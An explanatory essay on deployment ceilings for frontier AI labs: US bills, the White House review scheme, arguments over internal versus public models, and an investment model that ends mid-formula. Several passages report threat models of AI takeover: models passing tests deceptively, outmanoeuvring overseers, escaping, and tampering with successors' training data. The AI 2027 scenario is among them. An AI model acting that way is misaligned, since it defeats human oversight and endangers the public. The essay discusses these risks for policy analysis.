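# How ceilings on public deployment would change what frontier AI labs develop

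## What a ceiling on public deployment would restrict

A deployment ceiling limits which artificial intelligence models a company may offer to the public. The limit may depend on how capable a model is, whether a regulator has approved it, or how long ago the company finished it. The ceiling does not by itself limit training, so the company may still build a stronger model and use it internally. The companies concerned are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

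American legislators have discussed such limits for some years. A 2023 framework from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body, with testing before deployment as one condition of a licence, but none of this came into force. By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial frontier AI bills before it, but none had become law, and the White House had completed a voluntary review scheme.

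People who want ceilings mostly give two reasons. The first is misuse, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help a thief as well as the bank, and a lab with a mass market cannot vet every customer. The second is that testers need weeks or months with a model to learn what it can do, and defenders need a head start to repair any weaknesses it finds.

### From training run to public release

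A lab builds a frontier model by using a very large amount of computation to train a network on text, code and other data. It then trains the network further on tasks and feedback until it can follow instructions and use tools. By the time training ends, the lab has spent the money for it, whether or not a customer ever uses the model.

The next stage is internal deployment, which means any use of a model by the organisation that built it. It often begins before training has finished. Engineers have the model write code, run experiments, and produce or grade training data for its successor. Much of this is capability work, meaning research and training intended to make models more capable rather than to serve customers or add safeguards. So a model can contribute a good deal to developing its successor even if it is never released to the public.

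After that, a lab may grant limited access by releasing the model to chosen outside partners or agencies but not to the public. A security firm might use the model to look for bugs, or a government agency might test it. The last step is public deployment, in which the lab makes the model available to the general public or any paying customer, through an app or an interface that other companies build on. Some developers go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

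A deployment ceiling restricts public deployment, and some versions also restrict limited access. It does not restrict buying chips, training models or engineers' daily use of those models. Its direct effect is therefore to widen the internal-public gap, the difference in capability or time between a lab's best internal model and its best public one. Some gap exists without any rule, since labs test and refine models before selling them.

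The line between limited access and public deployment is less firm than the definitions imply. A lab with five outside partners is plainly not selling to the public, but a lab with five thousand business customers on an "early access" list more or less is. Any rule that stops public deployment but permits limited access needs somebody to decide who counts as a partner, and that decision may matter as much as the capability limit.

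### Four forms of ceiling

**A capability threshold** sorts models by what they can do. The nearest American example is in Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified set of tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Crossing that level brings a model within a review scheme but does not bar its sale. A strict threshold, which would stop labs from selling any model above it, would be a much harsher rule.

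**Approval before release** would be required under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on 3 December 2026 (news release, Targeted News Service). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would create a full licensing regime for advanced models, under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve each model before its developer could release it. Independent verification organisations would take part in the testing, whereas a rival bill would have the government test models directly. The act would not override stronger state laws.

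The MONITOR Act is unlikely to pass in the little time left before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse at that point, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The act also has no Republican backer for now, since Hashim and colleagues describe a different bill as the only bipartisan one of the three. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help.

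An approval rule keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas a power to block lets the model go on sale unless an official intervenes. The two have the same effect when the regulator is quick and well staffed, but very different effects when it is not. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a Senate draft that paired a power to block with a duty of care for AI firms.

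**A mandatory delay** holds a model back for a time, then allows its release. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation is close to this. According to a June analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint's central measure is a compulsory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could proceed anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A staff shortage would weaken this rule, whereas under an approval rule like Schiff's it would lengthen the wait.

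**Access by tier of customer** lets some buyers have a model before others, or instead of them. The White House scheme puts the federal government first, trusted partners second and everyone else later. The executive order describes a framework in which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help public bodies obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The same help is meant for companies that run critical infrastructure, among them small utilities, community banks and hospitals in rural areas.

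CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* fairly described the order as asking companies to share previews of powerful models before public release. But the 30 days in the order are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public one. A lab could comply fully and sell the model to everyone a day or a year after its partners got it.

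These forms of ceiling affect the gap between internal and public models differently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a lab's best model improves by 2 points a month on some capability scale, and the lab sells whatever the rule permits as soon as it can. Suppose also that the ceiling doesn't change the pace of progress, though that is the point in dispute. A three-month delay then keeps the public model 6 points behind the internal one. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the same delay leaves it 12 points behind. Under a fixed capability threshold, the gap at the original pace is 24 points a year after the lab reaches the limit, and it keeps growing until somebody raises the limit. Under an approval rule, the gap depends on how fast the regulator works and how often it refuses. Under the White House plan, the government's window accounts for at most 2 points of the gap.

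### The White House plan in practice

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would begin to use it. White House officials went through the framework with staff from large technology companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the policy then said that the vetting would concentrate on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would not apply to models with published weights (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

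The exemption for open models is defensible today because they trail the best closed models. It would be harder to defend if open models reached the level the NSA has set, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They objected partly on competition grounds, because the administration had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The administration had still not published the text on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could read the order but not the procedure that labs were supposed to follow.

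The scheme is probably best described as a voluntary review that a large lab would find awkward to refuse. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It is also weaker than an earlier draft. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme includes classified NSA benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. Hashim and colleagues went further in December and wrote that Schiff's approval rule would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. There is some support for that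 view, because in June the government and Anthropic were already in an open dispute over whether one of the company's models was too dangerous to sell, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reported.

### Limits on training and on capability

Much of the argument in late 2026 is about a different kind of rule, which would restrict what labs build or how fast they build it. People often describe these rules and limits on deployment in the same words. Schiff's news release promised guardrails on "frontier development", but the approval rule in his bill applies to releasing models, so a reader could easily mistake the MONITOR Act for a limit on training.

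Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, by contrast, is aimed at capability. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that the legislation would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Under such a ban, a lab could not build a superintelligent system even for internal use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, contains both a deployment ceiling and limits on capability work, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they discuss it. The three had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the Commerce Secretary could block a release,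 which is a deployment ceiling. The draft would also embed outside evaluators in the labs, with access close to an employee's, to test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, which would limit capability work itself. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

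Others have asked for control over the pace of research but said little about sales. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. That bill would have CAISI track such research, but it would not cap deployment or limit training. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability and Anthropic's proposed waiting period for newly trained models also cover more than what a lab may sell.

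Internal deployment falls between the two kinds of rule, and several advocates want the law to cover it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its co-signatories told Senate leaders on 16 September that models need more examination before deployment "both internally and externally", and cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. Three days earlier, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard. Unlike a ceiling on public deployment alone, a check on internal use would change what a lab can do with a model it has not sold.

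A ceiling on public deployment removes or delays revenue, so a lab may have less reason to train a stronger model. But the lab may still train it for other uses, such as helping to develop the next model in house, supplying government customers, or offering it abroad, where the ceiling may not apply.

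## Three views of how labs would respond

People who follow the industry disagree about what a lab would do if it could not sell its best model. Some expect it to train less, because new models would earn less. Others expect it to keep training and use the new models internally. A third group thinks keeping a dangerous model off the market is worth doing in either case. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, and several of the people below have made arguments for more than one.

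### A ceiling slows capability work

Training runs are expensive, and labs fund them with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers later. If a rule stopped a lab from selling its strongest model, the lab would collect less from customers now, and investors would provide less because they would expect lower sales from the next model, which the rule would probably cover too. The lab would then buy fewer chips or start its next run later. Expected sales matter at least as much as current ones, because a lab commits the money for a run well before it can sell the resulting model.

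In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarized a conversation with his guest Dylan Patel about the labs' finances. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were on course to control most of the world's usable computing power because they earn more from it than other buyers do and can therefore outbid them. If so, a ceiling on public deployment that cut those earnings would also cut what the labs could bid. They might lose less computing power than this suggests, since a ceiling on all the big labs would lower their bids together and make chips cheaper.

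Some people who want AI to slow down believe that commerce drives the race. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities and warned that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is describing pressures on his own company. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the incentives but not about who should act on them. Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Neither man was writing specifically about deployment ceilings, but if competition for sales drives the race, a rule that reduces sales should slow it.

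Some opponents of regulation start from a similar premise. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) rejects the case for slowing AI down because he doubts our ability to foresee the future and trusts people to work things out as they go. He also repeats his argument from six months earlier that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) use so much computing power that the industry needs all the capacity it is building. On that account, customer demand justifies the construction, so a rule that kept the most capable agents off the market would weaken the case for it.

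Politicians may well impose a ceiling to slow AI progress. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) expects Congress or the White House to try to slow AI fairly soon, and predicts that without a clever method they will use a blunt one. His examples of blunt methods include banning the deployment of new models and shutting down a lab or two. He doesn't recommend a deployment ban, but he counts it as a way to slow progress. Labs already face the question of whether their models can be released. In November, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer thought their companies' internal models could be released safely, and that this could significantly slow the AI boom. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

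Thompson's article, which is mainly about what the labs would gain from a slowdown, also contains a good reason to expect a smaller effect. He accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine, but he thinks slower progress would also suit the labs as businesses. Rapid improvement in models has left what he calls overhangs, and slower improvement would shrink them. One is a capability overhang, which generally means the gap between what models can do and what people have built with them so far.

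Thompson's example is the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep working on a task. He had argued that agents need a close fit between model and harness, so labs that built both would keep the profits, which tend to go to the integrated parts of an industry rather than the interchangeable ones. He has since wavered. He found that he could build a harness himself, though with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft would use its own harness and rotate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through it. If large customers can swap models that easily, a lab that has the best model for only a few months is in a weak position, and it needs time to build products that customers will stay with.

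A ceiling on every lab would provide some of that time. Each lab would lose the sales of its newest model, but it could keep selling older ones without worrying that a rival was about to release something better. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, similarly suggested that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. But a ceiling that hurts the labs less would also slow their research less, which is a problem for anyone who wants a ceiling for that purpose.

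How much a ceiling would hurt labs depends partly on how much customers spend on the most expensive models. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Chris Selland (2026) tracked about six weeks of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to some 400 models. About 80% of the volume went to models priced below $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and only 3.3% to models at $5 or more. Because these figures measure volume, they understate the most expensive models' share of spending. If the cheapest group cost $1 per million tokens and the other two groups cost $5, the most expensive models would still take about 9% of spending, and their true share must be higher. The data also exclude customers who buy directly from a lab, who may well choose better models.

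Investors may also mind delay less than the argument assumes. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and shareholders might react quite differently to a legal ceiling than to a short delay that Anthropic chose and could end when it liked.

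### A ceiling moves the work inside the lab

The fullest argument that delaying release can backfire is in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It concerns AI takeover, in which a system seizes power either for goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. The argument goes roughly like this:

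1. A lab deploys a model internally, where it does AI research and helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The lab releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. If not, the lab puts it to work internally and the cycle starts again.
3. The catastrophe itself would therefore happen after a public release, so release looks like the right moment to intervene.
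4. But the successor got its goals from the model that built it. Once a model with bad goals has fully automated the research, a check on its successor probably comes too late.
5. A delay to public release leaves the internal research alone, and meanwhile the internal-public gap grows.

The *AI 2027* scenario illustrates the fourth step. In it, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, whose goals are not those its makers intended. By that December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 doesn't kill off humanity until 2030, but by then no check on releases would help.

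The note's author thinks a lab could in theory refuse to release a model that was able to take over, but that this is very unlikely in practice. Such a model might behave well in tests in order to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. It would also be extremely useful, and with competitors close behind, the lab would be under pressure to sell it. Even if the lab refused, the model might escape, or somebody might steal its weights and deploy them.

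The note also describes the harms of a wide gap. The public and most of government would understand less about what AI can do, and power would concentrate in the few organisations with the best models. Society would also go without useful applications, such as tools for better collective reasoning and help for outside safety researchers. Limited access for selected researchers, officials and businesses would recover some of these benefits. The author still prefers full release, because it does more to reveal what the models can do and to inform the wider public.

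The note tentatively advises against delaying public deployment unless development and internal deployment slow down too. Its author is therefore wary of several rules that many safety advocates like, including legal liability for serious harm. Liability might make a lab slower to release a model without affecting internal use, which rarely harms outsiders directly. The AI Futures Project has since put more emphasis on slowing the research itself. In December, its researcher Eli Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal.

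The note's weak point is its assumption that internal research would continue at much the same pace after a ceiling cut off sales, which people who expect a slowdown deny. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, an essay Dwarkesh Patel published on 2 December 2026, is a better source of support for that assumption. Patel proposes that labs release each model publicly before using it to build the next one. He argues that without such a rule the gap between internal and public models will grow anyway, because the drawbacks of releasing models will grow for labs and the benefits will shrink.

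Patel says that releasing a model takes effort away from building the next one. Before a release, a lab has to build classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests), design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for things customers want, such as making slides or animated videos, which are of little use for AI research. Patel thinks slowing research in this way is good for humanity, but a lab in a race will resent it.

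Releasing models can also anger the public. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs end to end. After that, each release might put another group of workers out of work, and labs might fear a backlash or a harsh government response. Internal research provokes much less of either.

Meanwhile, the benefits of release fall. Patel reckons that a lab would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting a little more use out of today's models. He supports this with two figures from a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness, in a passage of the essay that *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes. According to the letter, Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from below 10% in the first half of 2026. Training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude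 take up over 70% of its computing power, by the letter's estimate. Patel concludes that the labs are really self-improvement companies "that happen to be serving users on the way".

A lab may spend 70% of its computing power on its own work and still depend on revenue from the other 30% to pay for it, so these figures don't show that customers have become unimportant. The figures also come from an outside investor's letter about a single company.

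Faster research would widen the gap even if the release schedule stayed the same, as in the earlier example of a three-month delay. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1*, describes how progress might seem smooth to people inside the company, who use each new version as it arrives, but would reach everyone else in larger and larger jumps.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made the commercial case for secrecy more than a year earlier, giving two main motives for keeping a model internal. The more obvious is to use the model as labour. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that could do their job might expand a staff of hundreds to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access to models "may quickly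 pale" by comparison. The other is to stay ahead of rivals. If whoever reaches human-level AI first takes most of the market, a leading lab has good reason to keep its best model away from competitors, who could otherwise buy access to it.

The paper's evidence that labs were already doing this was limited, as its authors acknowledged. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, a tool that generates speech, in house for more than a year. The paper also cites Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans only one product, a safe superintelligence. If it sticks to that plan, the public will probably never use any of its earlier models.

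A ceiling might even give a lab more computing power for research, because the same chips can serve customers or train models. Two recent suggestions for slowing AI rely on this. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta might shift computing power from research to running models for customers, and David Sacks has made a similar case for spending it on good products. A ceiling would push computing power the other way. If customers use at most 30% of Anthropic's computing power, as the leaked letter suggests, and a ceiling left a third of that idle, taking over the idle part would increase the computing power for the company's own work by at most about 14%. The company would also have to keep paying for those chips with less revenue.

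So far, competition has often pushed labs to release models quickly. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, but companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition. A ceiling would remove that pressure, at least for models above the limit. That is a reason to think it would shift work toward internal models, even if labs would not make that shift on their own. Mills's report suggests that quick releases may be becoming less common anyway. Her sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

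Patel's prediction also depends on labs following what he calls their raw incentives, and labs dispute that they do. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this is sometimes true, but adds that at other times the company doesn't do the right thing or has little choice. His reading seems fair, and a rule that works only if labs consistently act against their own interests is a weak one.

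### Holding models back is worth it even if the work continues

A ceiling can be justified even if it doesn't slow research. If nobody outside the lab can use a model, strangers can't use it to break into a hospital's network, however fast the lab is building its successor. In the meantime, defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic tested this reasoning in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Bankless' March podcast *Claude Mythos* described the company as giving the model to cybersecurity experts first so that they could prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei lists whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back among the things that decide whether people lose control of AI.

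Leicht's reason for wanting slower progress also supports giving defenders a head start. He worries that they will still be coping with Mythos when somebody publishes an equally capable open model. Defenders need time between the arrival of a dangerous ability and its spread. Holding a model back can provide some of that time, but only until a rival publishes one as good. Suppose defenders with early access need nine months to repair the worst flaws, and a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in six. Holding the first model back for four months gives defenders four months, but holding it back for a year gives them only six, because attackers can use the foreign model after that. A ceiling can't provide the remaining three months unless it also binds the foreign developer.

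The AI Futures note concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is likely to be harmful after that. It expects this change because society learns about a model's risks by using it, and wide release lets more people work on defences. If future superintelligent systems invent the worst weapons, preparing for today's particular threats matters less than how well society has handled the whole transition.

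The note also distinguishes biology from computer security. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a lab can train a model to refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders. In computer security, attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so refusals are a poorer substitute for withholding the model. The case for withholding may therefore be stronger for cyber risks than the danger alone would suggest.

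The note concedes that keeping public models permanently well behind might be the best policy if misuse were the only concern, because defenders would always have the better tools. But this would be expensive, require discipline, and be fragile. If the public model jumped forward because a lab gave up waiting or a rival released something better, society would face several steps of progress at once with little preparation.

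Labs have another reason to hold models back: when a lab sells a model, competitors can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). The note's author thinks speeding up rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage, but guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh it. A lab could also block customers from using a model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Patel doesn't object to released models that refuse such work.

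This benefit is also one of the motives for secrecy that Apollo attributes to labs. Stix and colleagues expected labs to keep models from rivals to win the race, whereas a safety advocate wants this done to slow it. Either way, the models stay inside the lab, and an outsider would have trouble telling which motive was behind the decision.

Supporters of a ceiling can also make a political case. Leicht argues that if AI advances too quickly, politicians may respond with something close to nationalisation, and that moderate slowing now could help the industry avoid it. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up a version of this argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The AI Futures note allows that delaying public release, even if harmful in itself, might be worth supporting if it made later limits on internal use easier to pass. The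 note asks people counting on this to admit it, at least to themselves.

Patel replies that if a lab's safeguards are too weak to stop a member of the public from misusing a model, they are too weak to trust while the same model builds its successor. A monitor that misses a user designing a weapon may also miss a model tampering with its successor's training data. AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing overall, but doubted his further suggestion that a trouble-free public release would be strong evidence that a model was safe for research. Anthropic accepts at least part of Patel's main argument, since its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

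Patel's reply works well against anyone who says that a withheld model is harmless, but less well against someone who worries mainly about misuse by strangers. A lab can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of customers, so it is consistent to trust staff but not the public with a model. That person still cannot claim that the ceiling has dealt with the danger of losing control.

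### The facts on which the views differ

The effect of a ceiling depends on how much of a lab's research is funded by sales. If current and expected payments from customers make up most of the budget, a ceiling should slow the work, and slow it more the longer it lasts. A three-month delay costs a lab three months of its newest model's sales, while a fixed threshold costs it all sales of models above the limit, although it can keep selling those below. If investors would fund the research anyway, or if older models bring in most of the money, the effect could be slight.

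The value of an unsold model is harder to estimate. A model that speeds up research is valuable to its owner, but better research doesn't by itself bring in money to cover the lab's expenses. Patel's argument that labs should prefer reaching superintelligence first to selling today's models assumes that superintelligence will eventually earn money. Under a mandatory delay, it could do so once the delay ended. Under a permanent threshold, the lab could never offer the public the model itself, so it would have to expect the rule to change or find another way to profit. The incentive to focus on internal work is therefore probably stronger under a temporary ceiling than under one expected to last.

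Alternatively, labs could keep a model private and sell what it produces. Mills reports that some people want frontier models to stay inside the top companies, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science and mathematics. Labs could also sell to governments, or to customers in countries without a ceiling. If these sales bring in nearly as much as sales to the public, a ceiling will change who uses the best models more than how quickly labs build them. The people who expect a slowdown are more likely to be right if the sales bring in much less.

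Outsiders could see some of these responses more easily than others. Anybody can test a model on public sale, but only chosen partners can test one under limited access, and few outsiders know much about the models that labs use internally. Stix and colleagues wrote that outsiders cannot confidently infer an internal model's uses or risks from public evidence. Leicht adds that much could go wrong between two quarterly reports, and that even embedded evaluators may struggle to follow the work once AI systems are rapidly building their own successors. A regulator that could see only public releases would have trouble distinguishing a lab that had slowed down from one that had stopped releasing its best work.

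## An investment model of a lab under a ceiling

A simple calculation shows how a model's expected sales and its value inside the lab together determine whether the lab trains it. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit is arbitrary.

### The decision to train

Suppose a training run costs I. If the lab may release the finished model, it earns S from the public, after paying to serve the customers. Whether or not it may release the model, it gets N from using it internally, mainly because the model speeds up work on the next one. A ceiling blocks release with probability p. The lab then expects N + (1 − p)S from the run, and it trains if this exceeds I. In other words, it trains as long as p is below

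1 − (I − N)/S.

The term I − N is the part of the cost that sales have to cover. Suppose I is 10 and S is 14. If N is 3, sales have to cover 7, which is half of S, so the lab trains unless the chance of a block is above 0.5. If N is 6, the break-even chance is 0.71. If N is 10, internal use pays for the whole run, and no ceiling on public deployment will deter it. People who expect a slowdown and people who expect the work to move inside the lab disagree about the size of N, but both could accept this formula.

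The formula also works for a rule that is certain to cost the lab a fraction of its sales. Suppose a new model sells well for twelve months, until something better replaces it. A mandatory delay on only one lab would cost it a twelfth of S for each month, so with N at 3 the lab would accept a delay of six months. A delay on every lab would cost each one much less, because the replacement would arrive later too. Delaying an income of 14 by three months costs only about 0.3 at an interest rate of 10% a year.

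Under a capability threshold, p is the chance that the model turns out too capable to sell, which the lab can lower by training a smaller model. The lab can also train the large model, keep it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. It then recovers part of the blocked sales, as it would by selling to a government or to customers abroad. If it can recover a quarter of S, the break-even chance for N = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it can recover half, the run is worth doing even when the model is certain to be blocked.

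But N depends on the ceiling. Suppose N is 6, of which 2 is the saving in engineers' time and 4 is what the model adds to the sales of its successors. A ceiling that might block only this model leaves N at 6. A lasting ceiling would probably block the successors as well. That puts the 4 at risk along with the 14, and the break-even chance falls from 0.71 to 0.56. A lab that wants the most capable system for reasons other than sales would be harder to discourage.

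N also brings in no cash. Suppose N is 12, which makes the run worthwhile under any ceiling. If older models bring in only 6 and investors will put up money only against expected public sales, the lab is 4 short and can't train the model, however useful it would be.

### Waiting for a ruling

The model so far assumes that the lab must either train now or never train, but a lab can usually also wait. A finished training run is an irreversible investment, since the lab can't recover the money if a ceiling then blocks release. The ability to postpone such an investment until more is known, which economists call the option to wait, has value of its own.

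Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now yields an expected profit of $300 in today's money. A firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has gone up, has an expected profit of $386. It gives up a year of sales but avoids the risk of owning an $800 factory worth $550. Pindyck notes that the uncertainty could also come from government policy, and he later applied this reasoning to telecommunications rules.

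Suppose the lab with N = 3 faces a ruling in a year that will block release with probability 0.4. Training now is worth 3 + 0.6 × 14 − 10 = 1.4. If the lab waits, it trains only after a favorable ruling, and then gains 3 + 14 − 10 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 7/1.1 = 3.8, given the 0.6 chance of that ruling and a year's interest, so the lab waits. It would wait even if the chance of a block were only 10%, because training now would be worth 5.6 and waiting 5.7.

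In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argues that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Delay would cost the lab about 0.4, because it would receive the gain of 7 a year late if the ruling is favorable. Training now carries a 40% chance of losing 7, an expected loss of 2.8.

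Good news has little effect on this comparison. If S doubled to 28, the lab would still wait, and it would train now only if S exceeded 58. Economists call this the "bad news principle". Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, credits it to a 1983 article by Bernanke and shows that the level of profit at which a firm invests may stay the same if profits change only in the range where they are already high.

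That result suggests a ceiling that rules out only a lab's biggest possible successes might hardly affect when it trains. Models of price ceilings point to a similar distinction. Ian Dobbs (2004) found that a monopolist facing a price cap and uncertain demand will generally invest too little and ration its customers, even when the regulator sets the best possible cap. Fabien Roques and Nicos Savva later found that in markets with a few competing firms, a well-chosen cap can bring investment forward, because firms no longer gain by holding back capacity to raise the price, but a cap set too low delays it. The comparison with AI is loose, because a firm under a price cap can still sell its newest product, whereas a lab whose newest model exceeds a deployment ceiling can't.

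#### What a lab can learn by waiting

Bernanke distinguishes what an investor can learn by waiting from what he can learn only after investing, and only the first is a reason to wait. Under an approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act, the regulator judges a finished model, so the lab has to spend I before it learns whether the model is approved. It can learn a little by watching how the regulator treats a rival's model, which gives every lab some reason to let another go first. Apart from that, the simple break-even of 0.5 applies again.

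A lab has more reason to wait when the law itself is uncertain. With p at 0.4, the lab in the example postpones its run while a bill is pending, but goes ahead under an approval rule with the same 0.4 chance of refusal. A threatened ceiling could therefore hold back more training than an actual one. Bernanke adds that uncertainty does not affect the decision if nobody expects it to be resolved soon, so a bill that might pass sometime in the next ten years would delay training much less than one with a vote due in March.

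He also shows how investment can stop for a time even though every available project would earn a return. In his example, energy exporters form a cartel, and nobody knows whether it will last. Investors in an importing country can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. While the cartel's future is unclear, they may build neither. As the cartel survives, they come to believe it will last, and they eventually invest all the money they have saved in energy-saving machines.

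A new ceiling might produce the same pattern. A lab unsure whether the rule would last could delay both buying capacity to serve the public and reorganizing around internal work, then commit heavily to one of them. So a dip in spending in the first year would be poor evidence that the ceiling had permanently slowed research.

### A model whose value keeps changing

A ruling arrives once, but the market for a model changes all the time. Pindyck covers this case too, using a result by McDonald and Siegel. Let V be the value of the finished project, which drifts at random from year to year. The firm should invest only once V reaches a trigger value:

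V\* = I × b/(b − 1)

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

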